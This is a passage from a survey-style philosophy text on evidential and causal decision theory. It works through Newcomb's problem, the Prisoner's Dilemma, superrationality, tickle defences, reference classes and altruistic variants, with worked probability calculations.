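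Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. At Lewis's payoffs, EDT favours cooperating even if Row thinks a match has a probability of only 0.51, although she should then expect a mismatch almost half the time. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also finds the objection unsound and sides with Lewis. Bermúdez's point is stronger when the players are exact copies. But two of the four outcomes are just as unlikely in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is nearly perfect, and two-boxers still use all four in the dominance argument.

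Mark Walker objected that Bermúdez assumed the Dilemma was harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez responded in 2015 by distinguishing parametric from strategic choice. In a parametric choice, only the agent's own act varies, and her environment fixes everything else. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what the others choose. Bermúdez held that the Dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's problem is not, because the predictor practically knows what the player will do, does not, strictly speaking, choose anything, and has no preferences among the outcomes.

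Walker denied that this distinction could refute Lewis. Badici disputes each of Bermúdez's reasons, replying that a reliable predictor may still be wrong and so need not know what the player will do, that it could have predicted otherwise, and that it presumably prefers being right if it is playing a prediction game. Sobel's *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* also gives the predictor preferences. It argues that some Newcomb problems are dilemmas between the chooser and the predictor, in which both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

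But Lewis's argument doesn't require the predictor to be a player. He claims that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner serves as the predictive process, and such a process doesn't need preferences. Neal calls Bermúdez's objection merely terminological because it doesn't affect what the players should do or whether EDT and CDT conflict.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, questions the claim about real life. Trade barriers, arms races and price competition are standard examples of the Dilemma, but the same parties usually face them repeatedly, and then always defecting is not in a player's interest. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's link between the two problems and recommends taking both boxes in a single round but one box if the problem recurs indefinitely. In a repeated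 dilemma, Row's choice in one round may influence Column's choice in the next, so cooperating can be right under CDT too. That influence violates the condition that Row has no effect on whether she gets the million. Repeated dilemmas are therefore not counterexamples to the reduction, which covers only one-off dilemmas, but they do suggest that one-off dilemmas are less common than Lewis implied.

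### A prediction about nobody in particular

Neal raises a different doubt about whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the last morning, each learns that she could change the payment to $1,000 for herself. The payoffs are the same as in the table above. If Sue is a fairly good simulation of Alice, she is an equally good simulation of Mary, another embezzler of the same type, so Sue's choice is not a prediction about Alice in particular. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor examines each player and makes a forecast about her.

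Neal compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to a problem he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box holds $1 million if more than half of some population takes only that box. A player who thinks she is typical of the population can treat her own choice as evidence about the others' choices, but nobody has predicted hers. He expects people to find two-boxing more natural here.

Lewis could reply that individual attention is one more inessential feature. His condition requires only a process whose result could warrant a prediction about Alice, and a forecast can be warranted even if it would be the same for Mary. Neal agrees that EDT and CDT conflict in the Dilemma. If Alice starts at even odds on what she will do, EDT favours cooperating if cooperating would raise her credence that Sue cooperates by more than 0.0005 and defecting would lower it by the same amount. So his objection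 does not undo the reduction, though it may weaken the intuition that one should cooperate.

He also considers whether Alice's own inclinations might remove the conflict, as the tickle defence claims for smoking. If all she shares with Sue is an inclination to take the money, and she can already feel that inclination, she learns nothing more about Sue by taking it. Ahmed answers, in a passage Neal quotes, that they may share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. Alice cannot find out where her deliberation leads until she has decided, so her decision is still evidence about Sue's.

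The argument from riches does not clearly favour cooperators here. Neal points out that if embezzlers from a single population pair up at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, and the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. Cooperators can do better only if the population contains groups with different rates of cooperation and people meet members of their own group. Suppose 90% of one group cooperate and 10% of another, equally large group do. A cooperator then has an 82% chance of meeting another cooperator, and a defector has an 18% chance. Cooperators average $820,000 and defectors $181,000, although within each group the defectors are $1,000 ahead. Neal still recommends defecting, because nobody can choose which group she belongs to.

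### Twins

The case for cooperating is most tempting when the likeness is complete. In a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the players reason alike, and at the limit they are exact copies in the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy speaks of "replicas" instead, since psychologists have also run the game with real twins. Real twins cooperate more often than strangers, but nothing suggests that they do so because of the argument that philosophers discuss. For exact copies, the argument is this:

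1. My copy will do whatever I do.
2. So either we both cooperate or we both defect.
3. I do better if we both cooperate than if we both defect.
4. I should choose the act that goes with the better of these two outcomes.
5. So I should cooperate.

A defector who agrees with Lewis can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. She can be certain that she and her copy will make the same choice, and she would be glad to learn that she was going to cooperate. But she compares her options while holding her copy's choice fixed. If the copy is defecting, she would get nothing by cooperating, and if the copy is cooperating, she would get an extra $1,000 by defecting. She thinks the comparison that fits her copy's actual choice is relevant, even though it includes an outcome that will never occur.

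The fourth step follows from EDT, but Douglas Hofstadter and John Leslie defend cooperation on other grounds.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) relies on the idea that reason is the same for everyone. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, all rational players will reach the same answer. Hofstadter concludes that each player should ask which answer would be best for her if everyone gave it.

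Hofstadter calls thinkers superrational if each of them, when deciding what to do, takes into account that the others are superrational too. The definition is recursive, since each thinker relies on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. The players may also choose at random. In a symmetric game, they all cooperate with the same probability p, and they pick the p that gives each of them the highest expected payoff.

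In Hofstadter's version of the Dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. If both cooperate with probability p, each can expect

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This is highest at p = 1, so superrational players always cooperate. Different payoffs can change the answer. If a lone defector got $10, the expected payoff would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Superrational players would then each defect with probability 1/3 and expect about $3.67, more than the $3 from certain cooperation.

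In the Platonia dilemma, the players have to randomise. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to 20 people who cannot communicate or share the prize. Each may send a free telegram. If exactly one person sends one, that person gets the billion; otherwise, nobody does. A player can win only by sending and loses nothing by it, but nobody wins if all 20 send or if none do. If each sends with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. This is highest at p = 1/20, where it is about 37.7%, so each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning.

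To carry out the plan, a player could roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. If it doesn't, she can win only by breaking the plan, which gives her a 37.7% chance if the other 19 keep to it. Hofstadter replies that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. That may be true, but it does not give her a reason to hold back once she has seen the roll. She has a reason only if she treats her own response to a bad roll as evidence of how the others respond to theirs, and a causal decision theorist would not let that evidence affect her choice.

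In 1983, Hofstadter asked 20 friends to choose a single move to play against each of the other 19. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. The 14 who defected got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Not all of the cooperators had followed his reasoning. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to the superrational argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would be better for him. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others but treated his final choice as independent of theirs. CDT allows this because his estimate of the others stays the same whichever act he considers.

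Hofstadter knew that his argument sounded like a belief in voodoo. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39, he says, the answers in other people's envelopes do not change, only her idea of what they contain. A defector can agree and use the same example against him. The girl has to work out 507 ÷ 13, and knowing that others will get the same result does not help her. She does not choose the answer that would be best if everyone gave it. If reason requires defecting, then all rational players will defect and get $19 each, which is just as uniform as all of them cooperating. Hofstadter says that a player should expect the others to match her whether she plays C or D. To conclude that she should cooperate, he has to compare the two uniform outcomes and pick the better one, and the defector rejects that step.

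### Leslie's doubles

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thinks that quasi-causation, his term for how his own choice guarantees that an exact double chooses the same, gives him a reason to cooperate. In his version of the Dilemma, he faces a computer replica of himself on a screen, and each has one button for confessing and another for not confessing. He gets a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if neither does. If only he confesses, he gets both amounts, and if only the replica does, he gets nothing. The replica has done the same as him each time he has bitten his tongue or waved his arms about, and Leslie thinks it would be silly to confess.

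Leslie answers the dominance argument by replacing the replica with an actor who tries to copy him and nearly always succeeds. The payoffs are the same, and confessing still gains a thousand minutes whatever the actor does. But confessing would be foolish, because it would almost certainly cause the actor to confess too. Leslie concludes that it is a mistake to treat the two choices as disconnected, as the dominance argument does. He says quasi-causation connects them in the replica's case, much as causation does in the actor's.

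A defector can agree with Leslie about the actor, since CDT also favours not confessing when confessing influences the other player. But she rejects the comparison with the replica. She says the replica would still have done what it did if she had chosen differently, and that any guarantee of a match guarantees only that she will not in fact choose differently. Leslie thinks the replica would also have chosen differently, and his main support for this is what he thinks people would do in front of the screen.

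Leslie's position also differs from EDT. He holds that one agent's behaviour can quasi-cause another's if both have a basis in similar factors, but that it never quasi-causes those factors. Suppose identical twins share a gene that promotes both smoking and a disease. One twin's smoking may then quasi-cause the other to smoke, but not to develop the disease. So Leslie can recommend both cooperating with a double and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Many people want both verdicts, but CDT rules out the first, and EDT gives the second only with help from something like the tickle defence. However, the twins' behaviour is connected only through the shared gene. If one twin's choice can ensure what the other does, Leslie needs to explain why it cannot also ensure the presence of that gene.

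Leslie applies the idea to imperfect doubles too. With a million minutes at stake against a thousand, he thinks there could be good reason not to confess even if the replica failed to match him 49% of the time. If confessing alone added only one minute to the million, any reliability above 0.5000005 would be enough. But he requires the match to come from a similarity in the agents' natures. If two people each swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping to be cured and the other hoping to die, neither quasi-causes the other to do it. When the prizes are this unequal, even a slight similarity between strangers could justify cooperating under EDT or on Leslie's view, which makes it important how strongly ordinary people's choices are correlated.

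## How much one's own choice reveals about another's

A player who treats her own choice as evidence about someone else's is using herself as a sample of one. She can learn a lot from that sample if she knows little about how people like her behave, but nothing if she already knows how they behave.

### A sample of one

Alice and Sue, the embezzlers in Neal's Prisoner's Dilemma, can each gain $1,000 by cancelling a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Suppose a fraction q of people like them cooperate by leaving the payment alone. Alice does not know q, and she thinks she and Sue are both typical.

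Neal describes Alice's credences about q with a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is symmetric around 1/2. With this distribution, she knows about as much as someone who has watched 2a people make this choice and seen half of them cooperate. If a = 1, she thinks every value of q is equally likely. A larger a concentrates her credence near 1/2. An a below 1 pushes it towards 0 and 1, which is suitable if she expects most people to make the same choice but does not know which one.

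Alice treats her own choice as one more observation. Her credence that Sue cooperates starts at 1/2, then rises to (a + 1)/(2a + 1) if Alice cooperates or falls to a/(2a + 1) if Alice defects. These two updated credences differ by 1/(2a + 1).

| a | Credence that Sue cooperates if Alice cooperates | Credence that Sue cooperates if Alice defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
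| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 499.5 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

EDT favours cooperating if this difference, multiplied by $1,000,000, is more than the $1,000 Alice gives up, which is true whenever a is below 499.5. She would need to have seen about a thousand people make the same choice before EDT favoured taking the money.

EDT favours cooperating much less readily when the differences between the payoffs are smaller. Suppose that Alice faces Hofstadter's payoffs instead (3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they differ). At a = 1, where she thinks every cooperation rate equally likely, she can expect 3 × 2/3 = 2 from cooperating and 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.33 from defecting, so even EDT favours defecting. At a = 0.5, she can expect 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 from cooperating and 5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2 from defecting, so EDT favours cooperating.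 With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperating only when a is below 2/3.

If Alice knows q, she learns nothing about Sue from her own choice, just as someone who knows that a coin lands heads 80% of the time learns nothing about the second toss from the first. Neal points out that this holds even if the same physical factors cause both women's choices. A common cause makes Alice's choice informative only while she is unsure what the cause is or what it does. So EDT can recommend that a novice cooperate and an expert defect, with the same partner and the same payoffs. Defenders of EDT can accept this, since they think the right choice depends on one's evidence. Causal decision theorists can take it to suggest that the correlation was never a good reason to cooperate.

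### The tickle defence

Alice also knows something about her own state of mind, and the tickle defence relies on this. Suppose she and Sue come from the same town. In half of all towns, 90% of people feel inclined to cooperate, and in the other half only 10% do. In both kinds of town, people follow their inclination 90% of the time. Alice does not know which kind of town she and Sue come from. If she considers only her own choice, her credence that Sue cooperates is about 0.70 if Alice cooperates and 0.30 if Alice defects.

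Now suppose she first notices an inclination to cooperate. Her credence that Sue cooperates rises to about 0.76 and stays there whatever she does next, because her town doesn't influence whether she follows her inclination. The inclination screens off the act, meaning that once she knows her inclination, her act gives her no further evidence about Sue. Under EDT, she should then take the $1,000.

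People do not always feel an identifiable urge. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a more general defence by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who thought an agent always has a "metatickle" available. In his view, a common cause can affect what a rational agent does only by affecting her beliefs and desires. If she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. An evidential decision theorist who reasons this way smokes in the smoking lesion problem and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Eells is right, EDT and CDT rarely differ on what a self-aware person should do.

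The defence requires a great deal of self-knowledge. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Simon Huttegger objects that neither Eells nor Jeffrey adequately explained how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires so completely.

Neal raises a different problem, which is that a common cause might affect the rule people use to decide. In his story, everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smokers get more cancer although smoking does not cause it. Interviewers find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The lesion that causes both smoking and cancer must then make people more likely to follow a rule such as CDT, which tells them to smoke. Since everyone has the same desires, a person cannot learn by introspection whether she has the lesion, so her choice is still evidence about it.

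Eells considered this possibility and rejected it because he thought a lesion could not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that this assumes everyone has correctly settled the dispute between EDT and CDT. Decades of argument over Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people can keep making mistakes about it. Neal's reply seems right, at least for any population that contains both one-boxers and two-boxers.

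Ahmed's objection, that partners may share a chancy way of deliberating, applies even if they follow the same rules. Suppose everyone starts out inclined to defect, but deliberation ends in cooperation for 60% of people in one kind of town and 40% in the other. Alice's initial inclination does not reveal which kind of town she lives in, so her credence that Sue cooperates is 0.52 if she herself cooperates and 0.48 if she defects. The difference of 0.04 is forty times the minimum at which EDT recommends cooperating at these stakes, though it is far too small for Hofstadter's payoffs.

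Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this route in the Prisoner's Dilemma but calls it absurd for the smoking lesion. Ahmed rejects it there because a real lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule could not explain that. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Neal suggests, because a lesion has to explain why all sorts of people smoke, while a shared way of thinking only has to explain how two partners respond to one problem.

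### What the player knows about herself

A player in Newcomb's problem knows many things about herself that the predictor does not. For the usual calculation to apply to her, Neal requires that none of this should change her credence that the predictor is right. If R is the predictor's accuracy and B is everything she knows, then

P(predictor is right | one box and B) = P(predictor is right | two boxes and B) = R

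B might include the fact that she lives in Paris, that she hated her course on decision theory, or that she has just thought of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes. If she thinks such a fact makes her harder to predict, the predictor's record with other people is a poor guide to her case.

The condition can fail even if the predictor is very accurate. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box would give her no evidence that it contains a million.

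Random choices cause a similar failure. Suppose that half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a player who has settled on a probability of 0.8 already knows that the predictor expects one box, so she learns nothing more about the prediction from the outcome of her random choice. Her knowledge of her plan screens off her act from the prediction, just as Eells thought knowledge of one's beliefs and desires would.

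Neal describes a predictor that he thinks is feasible today. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. To find out how often people in each category take one box, it first runs sham games with people who believe the games are real. Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% take one box. If the predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first, its predictions are correct for about 77% of one-boxers and about 77% of two-boxers. The random selection is needed to make these two rates equal.

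If a player knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. If she does not know her category, the condition holds exactly. Brain volume and gene variants are useful to the predictor because few people know their own. The cases in between depend on how much she knows about other people. Neal calculated the following credences for a player who starts out thinking every rate of one-boxing equally likely and faces a predictor that uses two categories and is right 70% of the time.

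| What the player knows | Her credence that the predictor is right |
|---|---|
| Her category, which holds half the population | 0.70 |
| Her category, which holds 20% of the population | 0.63 |
| That she has a trait the predictor ignores, shared by 20% of people (categories of equal size) | 0.56 |

Unusual people should trust the prediction less, but under EDT all of these players should still take one box, because the threshold is only 0.5005. In Neal's most lopsided example, the player gives the predictor a 0.769 chance of being right if she takes one box and a 0.287 chance if she takes both. The probability that the million is in the box is therefore 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, which makes her expected payoffs $769,000 and $714,000. Because a million is so much more than a thousand, private knowledge changes what EDT recommends only if it removes nearly all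 of the dependence between her choice and the prediction.

### A prediction about a whole population

In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, where the contents of the opaque box depend on what most of a population does, the player can calculate the strength of the evidence exactly. The organisers tell her that the proportion q of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, where R is a number such as 0.8. If she gives both values equal credence and considers herself typical, then Bayes' rule gives

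P(q = R | she takes one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

With R = 0.8, taking one box gives her a credence of 0.8 that the million is there, and taking both gives her 0.2.

She does not have to be sure that she is typical. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that she resembles the population, and that otherwise her choice is no more related to theirs than a fair coin toss. She then has a credence of 0.53 that the million is there if she takes one box and 0.47 if she takes both, so EDT still favours one box by a wide margin.

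Neal asks what could link one person's choice to the majority's if the population is the adults of Toronto. He suggests the climate, genes common in old local families, or a book that many people bought from the same shop. The player cannot list all the possible causes. But Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew the cause, whatever it was, so she should also take both when she does not know it.

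Ahmed rejects this form of argument. He thinks a person who has learned the cause faces a different problem from one who has not, because her act is no longer a sign of what is in the box. He believes that assuming this makes no difference to what she should do begs the question against EDT. The argument from riches is no stronger here than it was for randomly paired embezzlers, because the opaque box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

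### The choice of reference class

All of these calculations assume that both people are typical of some population, but everyone belongs to many populations. Statisticians call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem. Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the particular person who is deciding, and held that only beliefs about that person matter for her decision. It is difficult to derive these from beliefs about a random participant.

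Suppose that Alice has records of 2,000 embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. With a = 1,000, her own choice changes her credence that Sue will cooperate by only 0.0005, and under EDT she should defect. But suppose that ten of the 2,000 were accountants, like Alice and Sue, and that five of those ten cooperated. If she uses only the accountants, a = 5 and her choice changes her credence by 0.09, so under EDT she should cooperate. The accountants resemble Sue more closely, but there are also fewer of them, which gives Alice's own choice more weight.

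Alice's credence should reflect all her evidence, not just the class she prefers. The other 1,990 cases matter to the extent that accountants behave like other embezzlers. But ten accountants are too few to show how much the two groups differ, so her credence depends mostly on what she thought before she saw any records.

The choice of class can also reverse what EDT recommends. Neal imagines an election in which tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate and conscientious people the conservative. One voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and supports the liberal. She thinks conscientious people have their own way of deciding whether to vote, so her decision is evidence only about them. If she votes, she should expect more conscientious people to vote, and most of them support the conservative, so EDT recommends that she stay at home.

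Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. A defender of EDT could answer that the voter's choice is better evidence about what conscientious liberals will do than about what conscientious conservatives will do, so her voting might be good news after all. That may be true, but few voters could confidently judge which group they resemble more.

### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

If Alice had no records, she would have to rely entirely on her prior credences. The rules of probability allow her to treat her own behaviour and Sue's as independent, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent who favours simple hypotheses cannot do this in general.

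They consider an agent that is uncertain about its whole world, including its own policy. Each hypothesis combines a policy π for the agent with an environment ν, which may contain other agents. If w is the agent's prior credence, the degree of similarity between the two is

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

S is zero if the agent treats the policy and the environment as independent, and positive if it thinks they are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. The average of S over all hypotheses is the mutual information, which measures how much one could expect to learn about the environment by learning the policy.

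Suppose two players each either cooperate or defect, with a prior probability of one half for each option. The mutual information between their choices is 1 bit if the players are exact copies and 0.28 bits if their choices match 80% of the time. With Neal's payoffs, EDT begins to favour cooperating at a match rate of 50.05%, where the mutual information is less than a millionth of a bit.

The theorem is about the Solomonoff prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose Alice's way of deciding takes 1,000 bits to describe, and Sue's takes another 1,000 if it is unrelated. If they decide the same way, the program can use one description twice, and the total is little more than 1,000 bits. Worlds with similar agents therefore get far more weight than they would if each agent had to be described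 separately.

Program length depends on the programming language, but Meulemans and colleagues show that the prior links policy and environment whichever universal machine runs the programs. They also show that S has no upper limit. They suggest that such similarity commonly comes from a shared origin, as with AI systems built from the same base model, or from separate discovery of the same solution to a problem.

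This supports the idea that one's own choice is usually some evidence about other people's, but it does not show how much evidence Alice's choice is about Sue's. Meulemans and colleagues warn that S measures only how strongly a prior links the two, and that a prior could link an agent to others quite unlike it. In some of their examples, a prior with very strong links makes the same predictions as one with none. They conclude that an agent who is part of the world it models should reason as EDT recommends, and they define new kinds of equilibrium on that basis. But a causal decision theorist can accept the theorem and still defect, because the theorem concerns what an agent should believe about others, not whether those beliefs should affect its choice.

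### Agents who never meet

The evidence is hardest to assess when contact with the other agents is impossible. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers the idea that the universe is so large that it probably contains many civilisations that can never influence one another. Some of their members may reason much as humans do but have different goals. If a human gives some weight to those goals, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere give some weight to human goals, and everyone may be better off. The agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a vast number of players.

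Treutlein divides the players into types according to their values and circumstances. A player's compromise is evidence that other players will compromise too. This is a loss to her if they are of her own type, because they share her goals, and a gain if they are of a different type. She should weight the loss by her credence that another player is of her type, and the gain by her credence that the player is not. Treutlein argues that these credences can include doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough, so the model needs no separate measure of similarity.

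The gains from compromise shrink quickly as players become less confident that others have different goals. Suppose there are two types of player with different goals, and each player divides one unit of resources between the two goals. Returns diminish, so spending x on a goal produces a value of √x. Let p be each player's credence that another player is of the other type. If everyone gives a share x to the other type's goal, each player can expect (1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x from each of the others, compared with 1 − p if nobody compromises.

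| p | Best share to give away | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% |

When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter, because each player gives less and expects less in return. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if the value of resources is logarithmic. If a player is certain that everyone else is of her own type, she has nobody to trade with, so the gain is zero.

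Alice could in principle learn q from enough records of how other embezzlers behaved. Nobody can collect such records from a civilisation that is out of reach, so a human's credence that her choice is evidence about agents there has to come from her prior and from what she knows about minds on Earth, and she could not correct it by observing those agents.

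## When one agent's choice is evidence about another agent's fortune

In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice is evidence about how much money she will get. A choice could also be evidence about how much someone else will get. Suppose Ann can take the $1,000 in the transparent box or leave it, and whatever is in the opaque box goes to Bea. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected Ann to leave the $1,000, and nothing if it expected her to take it. The predictor is right nine times in ten, both about people who leave the money and about people who take it. Leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

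Neal excludes such cases from the standard problem by stipulating that players do not care what anyone else receives. Without that restriction, the right choice may depend on how much Ann cares about Bea, who also has decisions to make.

### How much Ann cares about Bea

Let w be the value that Ann places on a dollar for Bea, compared with a dollar for herself. If w = 0.01, she would give up $1 to get Bea $100. Under EDT, her options have these values:

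Leave the $1,000: w × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000w

Take the $1,000: 1,000 + w × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + 100,000w

Leaving the money has the higher value if 800,000w is more than 1,000, or w is more than 0.00125. So Ann should leave it if she would give up $1 to get Bea $800. For a predictor with accuracy r, the threshold for w is 0.001/(2r − 1). This is 0.005 at 60% accuracy and 1 at 50.05%, where Ann has to care about Bea as much as herself.

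Under CDT, Ann should take the $1,000 however large w is because, as in the standard problem, taking it is worth 1,000 more than leaving it, whatever her credence p that the opaque box is full. If she cares more about Bea than about herself, she can take the $1,000 and give it to Bea.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, describe a case in which both prizes go to other people. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, then under EDT one-boxing saves nine lives in expectation and two-boxing saves two. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing whatever the opaque box holds, so the two theories still disagree when the player is an altruist.

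But MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruism matters if she is unsure which theory is right. They think she should hedge, giving more weight to a theory if more is at stake according to it. One way to do this is to multiply the advantage each theory gives to its preferred act by her credence in the theory. In Ann's case, leaving the $1,000 is better by 800,000w − 1,000 according to EDT, and taking it is better by 1,000 according to CDT. If c is her credence in EDT and 1 − c her credence in CDT, she should leave the money when

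c × (800,000w − 1,000) > (1 − c) × 1,000

which simplifies to cw > 0.00125. If she cares about Bea as much as about herself, a credence in EDT of just over one in 800 is enough.

The stakes under EDT grow if other people face similar choices. Suppose there are 100 other pairs like Ann and Bea, and that Ann's leaving the money would raise by 0.04 her credence that each of the other choosers leaves it. Her credence that each of the other opaque boxes is full then rises by 0.032. Suppose also that Ann values a dollar for any of these people at w = 0.0005, which is below the threshold. Counting only Bea, leaving the money is worth $400 to Ann. The other pairs add about $1,600, so EDT now favours leaving it. Under CDT, the stakes are still $1,000, because Ann does not influence what happens to the other pairs.

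The argument depends on a common scale for the two theories' values and on the premise that one should hedge at all. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging against the view that Ann should simply do what the correct theory recommends. In their example, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box holds a million doses or none. Even a person who is fairly confident of CDT might well leave the gum. But with enough correlated agents, a tiny credence in EDT would decide nearly every altruistic choice on which the theories differ, and a causal decision theorist may take that as a reason to distrust hedging.

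CDT can favour giving up the $1,000 for other people's benefit if people choose before the boxes are filled. In *Newcomb's Altruism*, a question posted on a forum, everyone in the world gets a million dollars if the predictor expected most people to take one box. The questioner then replaces the prediction with a count of the actual choices, made before the boxes are filled. Suppose there are N people, and a player thinks every possible rate of one-boxing is equally likely. The chance that her choice decides the majority is then about 1/N. If it does, N people get a million dollars each, so her expected effect on everyone's total is about $1,000,000. Under CDT, she should take one box if she values a stranger's dollar at more than about a thousandth of her own.

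### Whether Bea should pay Ann

Bea would be glad to hear that Ann had left the $1,000. Suppose that after the prediction, Bea unexpectedly gets a chance to offer Ann $1,100 to leave the $1,000. Half of all people in Ann's position would leave it without an offer. The predictor can tell them from the others nine times in ten, but it did not foresee any offers.

| | Share who leave the $1,000 | Credence in a full box if Ann leaves it | Credence in a full box if Ann takes it |
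|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Offer that persuades half of the others | 75% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Offer that persuades everyone | 100% | 0.50 | (nobody takes it) |

The more people the offer persuades, the less their choices indicate about the box. If everyone accepts, Ann's choice is no evidence, because people who would have taken the $1,000 now leave it too. On average, Bea's credence that the box is full stays at 0.5 whether or not she makes an offer. Both theories imply that she should keep her money. Under EDT, she considers what her own act indicates, and her offer indicates nothing about the contents.

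The answer changes if the predictor foresees offers. Suppose Ann will leave the money only if Bea pays her, and the predictor is right 90% of the time about what Ann finally does. Under EDT, offering is worth $900,000 − $1,100 = $898,900 to Bea, and not offering is worth $100,000. Under CDT, she saves $1,100 by not offering. Bea is now in the Newcomb player's position, because predicting what Ann will do depends on predicting what Bea will do.

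If Bea can make the deal before the prediction, and the predictor will take it into account, the theories agree again. A contract that raises the chance of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9 by influencing the forecast gains her $800,000 on average. But the contract has to be binding, because if Bea could still withdraw after the prediction, CDT would favour withdrawing, and a good predictor would expect that.

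### What Bea learns by watching

Suppose there is no offer and Bea sees Ann leave the $1,000. Bea's credence that the opaque box is full should then be 0.9, and it should be 0.1 if she sees Ann take the money. Followers of EDT and CDT can agree on this, because the theories differ about how to choose and Bea is not choosing anything. For her, Ann's act is ordinary evidence about what the predictor probably expected. Neal makes the same point about an onlooker who sees someone decide to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

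Ann can draw the same conclusion from her own choice. Nozick wrote in Gardner's column that the choice made by the man with the uncertain father legitimately affects "our (and his)" estimate of who the father is. Once Ann has left the $1,000, she should be as confident as Bea that the box is full, even if she follows CDT. EDT and CDT disagree only about how she should compare her options before she chooses.

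In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent called Carl, who follows CDT, makes this comparison by performing "surgery" on his causal model, the kind of intervention that Sjölander uses to define CDT. The surgery cuts the link between the act and the predisposition behind it, so he learns nothing about the box by supposing the act. Bea has no reason to cut that link, because she wants to infer Ann's predisposition from an act it helped to produce.

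Causal decision theorists think Ann should ignore the evidential link between her choice and her fortune, because she wants to know what difference each act would make. The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's correspondents, complained that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people instead of the alternative payoffs for one individual. Bea is in effect working out which group Ann belongs to, but on this view Ann cannot change groups by leaving the $1,000.

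Under EDT, Ann evaluates her acts with the same conditional probabilities that an outsider would use to predict their results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that one can estimate these probabilities just by observing similar agents facing the same decision. Defenders of EDT can add that the causal calculation uses figures Ann does not expect to come true. Suppose she cares about Bea as much as about herself and starts with p = 0.5. CDT then gives leaving the money a value of $500,000, although she knows that if she leaves it she will expect Bea to get $900,000. A causal decision theorist replies that only the difference between the two options matters, and that whatever p is, taking the money makes the two women together $1,000 richer.

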